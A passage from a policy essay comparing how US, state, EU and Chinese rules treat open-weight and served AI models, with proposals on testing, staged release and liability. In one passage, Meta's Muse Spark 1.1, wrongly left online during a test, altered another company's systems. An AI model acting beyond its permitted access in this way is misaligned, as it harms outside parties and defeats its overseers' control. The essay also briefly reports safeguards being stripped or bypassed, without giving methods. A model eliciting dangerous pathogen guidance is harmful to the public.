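The law applies more clearly to sharing a model's weights than to providing access to the model. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone the weights probably releases the technology, so Anthropic would have had a weaker legal argument if it had privately sent Fable's weights to a foreign customer. If it had published them for everyone, the exemption for freely available technology would probably have applied, which is the same gap that the abandoned 2025 rule on weights had.

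By Anthropic's count, the directive cut off hundreds of millions of people from Fable. But anyone could still download Kimi K2.7, which had matched Fable's exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests.

### How the directive ended

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal authority. Members of Congress had already questioned the directive in a June 18 letter, calling it a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

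On June 26, the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. The exemption did not cover Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown had also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

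On June 30, the department withdrew the remaining controls, which it had imposed 18 days earlier, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return for the withdrawal, the company had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also offered the government early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards.

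Spencer Fane notes that the withdrawal was conditional, with the department keeping the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter didn't define a breach or provide for a hearing or appeal. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law didn't require them to.

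The directive therefore fails several tests that public-health ethicists apply to compulsion. The government gave little public justification, restricted millions of people because of a narrow problem, and had no settled procedure for ending the restriction. It might have achieved the same result by requiring a better classifier while the models stayed online. Officials who feared an imminent attack could reasonably have acted first and asked for the classifier later, but they haven't shown publicly that they had reason to fear one.

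### The federal review that leaves out open models

On August 4, the White House showed AI companies the framework that the June order had called for, but it hasn't published the document. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*) that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Neither part of that description has a clear definition. The framework also states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

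A developer can submit a covered model for review by officials from several agencies up to 30 days before release. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

The review is voluntary, but developers may find it hard to refuse after what happened to Anthropic. On the same day in June that some customers regained access to Mythos, another developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Spencer Fane identifies the release as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and argues that the threat of sudden, legally binding directives makes the voluntary system coercive in practice.

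Leaving out open models gives their developers one less hurdle. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some people expect this to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Others fear it will hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Even companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model.

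The exclusion is odd from a safety perspective, since a review before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. It also means the framework doesn't cover the Chinese open-weight models that most worry U.S. officials, though their developers might have declined a voluntary American review anyway.

The exclusion of open-weight models from the framework may be temporary. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to extend it to those models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Some members of Congress want a more public system. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that a civilian agency should oversee frontier AI where people can see and question its decisions.

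The White House accord of September 29 is another set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments apply to companies, and several of the six publish some of their models' weights, so an auditor could presumably examine how a company decides what to publish. Until the government issues the standards, it won't be clear whether they require anything extra before a company publishes weights. The six don't include any of the Chinese developers behind the strongest open-weight models.

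### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes no exception for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer "deploys" such a model by making it available for others to use, modify or copy, whether by serving it or by publishing its weights.

California's SB 53 requires a developer that deploys a new frontier model to publish a report describing the model and its intended uses. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require a licence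 or forbid the release of a dangerous model, so a developer that honestly described a serious risk could still publish the weights.

Under the law's rule on marginal risk, a developer also doesn't have to count the danger of information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI systems that includes large language models). This exempts information found in an encyclopedia, but not information available only from a rival's open-weight model. OpenAI therefore couldn't have dismissed a catastrophic risk from gpt-oss under this rule just because DeepSeek R1 offered the same information.

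The computing threshold limits the law's effect on open-weight models. A model that uses 50 billion weights per token would need about 330 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁶ operations, so it could be very good at hacking and still fall below the threshold. Someone who fine-tunes a published frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer unless they use that much computing power themselves.

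New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies equally to served and published models, as California's law does. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with transparency duties close to California's. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

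A developer that publishes weights will probably report fewer incidents under both laws, because it sees less of how its models are used. This could make open-weight models look safer in official statistics than they are.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Pillsbury reported in June 2026 on a bipartisan draft bill that would create a federal system for AI governance and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

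### China

China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. All of these companies must control what their models produce, and many must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A developer that only publishes weights doesn't offer such a service. If another company uses those weights to run a chatbot for the Chinese public, the rules apply to that company. China therefore regulates the host, which can see and block requests, more than the publication of weights.

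The government also has less formal ways of stopping a release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government certainly could have prevented the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and so evidently didn't consider the risks unacceptable. That seems right, although officials may also have privately asked developers for changes.

Webster sees several benefits for Beijing in open models. They spread Chinese technology abroad, may win goodwill and cloud customers, and challenge the high prices of American companies. They also help Chinese start-ups attract investors and staff when a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve many users themselves.

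Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will restrict open weights because dissidents could use them. The strongest models need expensive hardware, and anyone who used one to reach a large Chinese audience would still need online platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. He thinks it more plausible that officials will act when open models make cyberattacks on China too easy.

President Xi made four points about AI in his July speech in Shanghai. He encouraged open source in the first and called for security and control in the second, and he ended with a warning about loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

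Newer measures in China could change the balance between the two kinds of release. China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. Earlier versions were guidance and carried no penalties. In November, the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life. The Commerce Ministry's October proposal is more specific, with export controls that would be stricter on weights than on API access.

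### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duty | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | Placing the model on the EU market | Documentation, information for other companies, copyright policy, data summary | Removes the first two duties if the model counts as open source |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model | None in the text, but some duties become harder to meet |
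| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | A letter from the Commerce Department | Get a licence before giving foreigners access | Generally exempts the model |
| US review framework of August 2026 | State-of-the-art abilities and national security risks in a closed model | None; developers may submit the model for review | Excludes the model for now |
| White House accord of September 2026 | A company's agreement | None in law; companies promise safety teams and outside audits | Undecided until the standards appear |
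| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; some duties also require $500 million in revenue | Publish reports and risk plans, report incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish risk plans, report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Control outputs; often also a security assessment and registration | Publication alone doesn't trigger the duties, but hosting does |
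| China's proposed export controls | Sending restricted AI technology abroad | Get a licence | Stricter than for API access, with simpler licensing for open source |

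## Should obligations depend on how a model is released?

The launch of a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026 set off an argument in Washington about whether to restrict open weights. The model came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, and Moonshot published its weights on July 27. On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some US officials wanted to revive plans from a year earlier for limiting the use of Chinese models. Officials had considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, issuing a warning about them, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation had stopped all these plans.

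Officials then accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the accusation technically weak and cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Anthropic's Fable 5 had come out too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3's training.

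Microsoft published an open letter supporting open weights, which 179 companies signed on July 24. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed later, but Anthropic did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

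The administration backed off for now after the industry protested, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

### What each side stood to gain

Many of the letter's signers make money from open-weight models or save money by using them. Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their cloud services, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run them. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that also signed, said in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that the company had cut its AI spending nearly in half by using GLM-5.2 and Kimi. The same article lists DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens and Fable 5 at $50, a 57-fold difference.

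That difference is also why Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit from limits on Chinese models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. OpenAI signed the letter, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, add that the two companies wanted government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta as well.

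Companies behind the more moderate proposals have interests too. Z.AI helped write a framework that presents a Z.AI model as a good example. Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, recommends it as a stage before publication.

### Five positions

The July letter urges governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. It accepts that a developer can't control published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. Its best argument is that relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because a fault or break-in at one provider could affect a large part of the economy, and outsiders might have no way to detect it. If the weights are public, many more people can look for faults and build safeguards.

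Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but he objects that its signers assume broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the opposite in biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Waiting for demonstrated harm also means acting only after the release that causes it, which may be acceptable for phishing but not for a pandemic.

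The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, wants the law to encourage open releases. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats without breaking competition law. The institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that use this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The safe harbour would not protect anyone from lawsuits by victims of misuse.

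The best argument for this trade is that American companies publish weights irregularly, so businesses can't plan around the next release and start with Qwen or DeepSeek instead. The main objection is that a release schedule would put pressure on the evaluators, since a company that had promised a model by June would have a legal as well as a commercial reason to want it to pass quickly. Companies could also avoid the commitment by not using the safe harbour.

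Amodei and MacCarthy would require the same tests for open and served models of similar ability. They argue that nobody can know whether a model is dangerous without testing it, whatever the developer plans to do with the weights. MacCarthy cites Muse Spark 1.1, a served model from Meta. During a security test, a contractor's mistake left the model connected to the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from the tests that Muse Spark 1.1 should undergo.

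The usual objection is that the tests would examine the wrong model, because attackers will use a copy without safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked such a copy how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from served models through fine-tuning or distillation. But a provider can close the account of someone who does this through its own service, so I find the reply only partly convincing. A better reply is that regulators can require developers to test a copy without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

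Equal tests would also have to cover foreign models. Just Security proposes requiring models to pass them to enter the American market, and notes that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass a review of content controls before they offer a model to the public. Beijing could therefore hardly call such a condition unfair in principle. Amodei thinks the tests would need to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to them because biological weapons threaten it too.

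Concordia AI and Z.AI would treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of ability if its developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer would then give up controls that a provider keeps when it serves the model itself. The main objection is that their framework doesn't quantify this difference, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same model.

Finally, Thinking Machines and Özcan and colleagues would widen access in stages. Thinking Machines' rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". A developer might first offer an API to a small group. It could then give vetted defenders hosted fine-tuning and vetted researchers access to the model's internals, before opening a monitored service to the public. Each stage gives defenders time and reveals how people misuse the model while the developer can still withdraw access.

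Nobody has settled what evidence should allow a developer to move to the next stage, which is the weakness of this approach. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out what should make a developer pause. Until this is settled, a developer under pressure from rivals could move on simply because a planned date has arrived.

A law could combine several of these positions by requiring the same tests for everyone, setting a lower danger threshold for published weights, and staging releases when the test results are unclear. The letter's signers would probably resist the lower threshold, but they favour rigorous evaluation.

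### How Concordia AI and Z.AI judge a release

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, asks developers to consider four factors:

| Factor | What it covers | How publishing the weights changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under whose oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, without the developer's checks |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
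| Enabling capability | What the model makes possible | The developer has to count what a well-resourced attacker could get by altering it |
| Societal resilience | How well society can prevent harm or recover from it | Defenders get the model too, which may strengthen it |

Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. Because the skilled groups can share altered copies of the model, the model's developer can't assume that ordinary users will face the original safeguards.

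The risk created by a release depends on the environment, the attackers and the model's abilities. A model crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society is resilient enough to absorb. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next if, for example, hospitals had become much better at repairing their software. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge these factors together instead of setting a separate test for each.

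The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone alters the model to cause harm, so the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and some monitoring of their effects. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with additional protections. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

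Publishing a model's weights matters most in the yellow zone. A yellow-zone model is tolerable because of the provider's checks, filters and monitoring, which the developer loses by publishing the weights. The developer should therefore keep the model behind an API, or give it only to approved users, while gathering more evidence. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't suspend it, so hosting companies and defenders have to limit the damage.

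### What happened with GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 to illustrate staged release. Z.AI launched the model on August 14, 2026, three months before their framework came out, but held back the weights for two weeks. Z.AI writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on the Chrome browser, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that Z.AI meant to make the model better at finding flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended.

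While Z.AI withheld the weights of GLM-5.3, paying subscribers could use the hosted model, and the company could control which capabilities each user had. It reserved sensitive exploit functions for vetted security partners and added safeguards against malicious requests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

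Z.AI published the weights on August 28, after what IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes as two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had acknowledged it would then lose control over how people changed or used the model. The vetted partners' special status lost most of its purpose that day, because anyone with enough hardware could try to get the same functions from the weights.

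The delay was better than none because it gave Z.AI a chance to change its mind and gave partners some time with the model before attackers had the weights. But Tse and colleagues say only that Z.AI published once its evaluations and release preparations were complete. They don't give the results or say which zone the model belonged in, so we don't know whether the model passed the evaluations. Anthropic's researchers later got past the published model's safeguards with simple tricks. By the framework's logic, Z.AI should have been able to say which of the four factors had improved enough in those two weeks to make publication acceptable.

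### Equal tests, different pass marks

A country could require the same tests for everyone and still set different release rules for models with the same score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would enable 40 successful attacks a year if nothing restrained its users, and that the country would tolerate ten.

| How the developer releases the model | Share of attacks that controls or defences stop | Attacks that succeed | Acceptable? |
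|---|---|---|---|
| Served, with strong controls | 90% | 4 | Yes |
| Served, with weak controls | 50% | 20 | No |
| Published | 0% | 40 | No |
| Published, after the country improves its defences | 80% | 8 | Yes |

The limit of ten attacks is the same in every row, but it implies different limits on the model's ability. With strong controls, a provider could serve a model that would otherwise enable up to 100 attacks, because the controls would stop 90 of them. A developer who published the weights could release only a model that would enable at most ten, unless the country's defences improved. The same limit on attacks therefore leads to a lower capability threshold for open weights, without any prejudice against openness.

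The calculation depends heavily on the 90% figure, which a provider has an interest in exaggerating. A regulator should therefore give a served model credit only for safeguards that outside testers have found effective. If anyone could get around a served model's safeguards in an afternoon, it should face the same limit as a model with published weights.

The numbers also depend on the assumption that attackers have no comparable model. If they already had one, a regulator would have to decide whether the limit of ten applies to the attacks each release adds or to the total.

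Amodei says people should test whether open models are riskier instead of deciding in advance. That is sensible as long as the tests measure what people could do with a model after its release.

Some risks don't depend on how a model is released. Muse Spark 1.1 did its damage during a test, when a mistake gave it access to the internet. Every developer should therefore have the same duty to isolate models securely during testing.

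### Duties that follow control

Buytaert argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should have duties over what it controls, and compares AI to driving. Carmakers certify that their cars meet safety standards, and drivers have to pass a test. A bar can lose its licence, and in many American states victims can sue it for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts them. Each rule applies to someone who could have prevented an accident.

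Applied to AI, the principle might lead to these duties:

| Who | What they control | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a served model | Accounts, filters, logs and updates | Test the model, monitor its use, report incidents, repair or withdraw it |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Training, and the decision to publish | Test altered copies, remove dangerous knowledge where possible, delay or withhold the weights if necessary |
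| Download site | The files it offers | Show where each model came from and check files for tampering |
| Hosting company | Customers and requests on its machines | Check customers and monitor use, as a provider would |
| Modifier | Its own changes, and whether to share them | Disclose the changes and test again if they could add danger |
| Product builder | The data and tools the model can reach | Limit permissions, require human approval for risky actions, keep records |
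| User | How they use the model | Answer for deliberate misuse |

Product builders can prevent some harm whichever kind of model they use. A coding assistant may write a command to delete a company's customer records, but the command will fail if the builder hasn't given the assistant permission to delete anything.

The principle leaves a gap, however, when someone runs a model on their own computer, because that person controls everything that matters and authorities can do little about an attacker they can't identify. Taken too literally, the principle would also reward developers for giving up control. A developer that published its weights could say it had no duties because it had no logs to monitor and no access to withdraw. But it did control the decision to publish, so the law should require more of developers before release if they will be able to do less afterwards.

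People who modify open-weight models are the hardest case. Tse and colleagues leave open who should be responsible when someone alters such a model for harmful purposes. I would hold a person who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and posts the result responsible for that new release. The original developer should share responsibility if it never tested for such an obvious change. A hospital has done much less wrong if it accidentally weakens a model's refusals while training it on medical notes and keeps the model to itself.

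Modifiers can also improve a model, not just remove its safeguards. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from later training. Z.AI had an unusually skilled team and plenty of computing power, but another company could in principle do the same to any published model. A rule that applied only to those who train models from scratch would not cover this later training.

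Developers can try to impose duties on hosts by contract, as Z.AI does in its licence for GLM-5.3. According to noze's article *GLM-5.3*, a company that hosts the model for others must pass a security review by Z.AI if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.AI decides what the review covers. The condition would apply to Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not to small hosts, which may have weaker checks and fewer staff to run them. Legal duties should instead depend on how dangerous the model is and how many unverified customers can use it.

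The American plan to make hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models was too strict. No company can guarantee the security of a model it didn't train, so cautious companies would have stopped hosting Chinese models. A duty to take reasonable precautions would be easier to meet.

### Liability instead of approval

A government could also let developers publish what they like and make them pay for any harm their models cause. Harmless models would then reach users without delay, officials wouldn't have to predict which models are dangerous, and the decision to publish would stay with the developer, which knows the most about its own model.

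Liability gives a developer reason to choose the safer release only if it expects to pay for most of the damage. Suppose a company would earn $30 million from either publishing or serving a model. Publishing would cause $100 million of damage, and serving would cause $20 million because the company's controls would stop most attacks. If victims could recover all their losses, the company would serve the model and keep $10 million. But private use leaves little evidence, so suppose victims can trace only a tenth of the damage from published weights and half of that from the served model. The company would then pay $10 million in either case, so liability would give it no reason to prefer serving, although publishing would do five times as much damage.

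Liability is even weaker against catastrophes. If a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. A company with $5 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected payment is $5 million, or 0.5% of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance would help, but probably no insurer would cover $1 trillion.

Liability suits frequent, moderate and traceable harms, such as fraud through a hosted chatbot, while approval before release suits harms that no company could pay for. The two can also support each other. If courts treated a failure to run the tests required for approval as negligence, victims would have one less thing to prove, and developers would have a stronger reason to test.

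Another option is to let the state sue before anyone is hurt. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the results, and let the attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Repeated tests are most useful for served models, because the provider can act on a bad result. For an open-weight model, most of the protection has to come from testing before release.

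### How rules could change developers' choices

A badly designed rule could lead developers to publish the weights of models that they should serve through monitored interfaces. The American review framework of August 2026 covers only closed models, so a developer can avoid it by publishing the weights. The exemption may end if open-weight models' abilities improve sharply, according to insiders cited in 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency. A developer that expects the exemption to end has a reason to publish its weights before then.

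Other rules would also influence the choice:

| Rule | What it would encourage | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model with its safeguards on | Publishing | The developer gets credit for safeguards that users can remove |
| Test every model as attackers could use it | Serving the dangerous ones | Only a provider can rely on outside controls to pass |
| Make developers pay for harm that victims can trace | Publishing | Private use leaves less evidence |
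| Make hosts guarantee security | Using the developer's own service | Independent hosts drop the model |
| Offer antitrust protection in return for open releases | Publishing models that pass an evaluation | The company gains a legal benefit |

A rule should not affect how developers release harmless models. Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. The exemption should depend on what the model can do, since a small company can build a dangerous model from someone else's weights.
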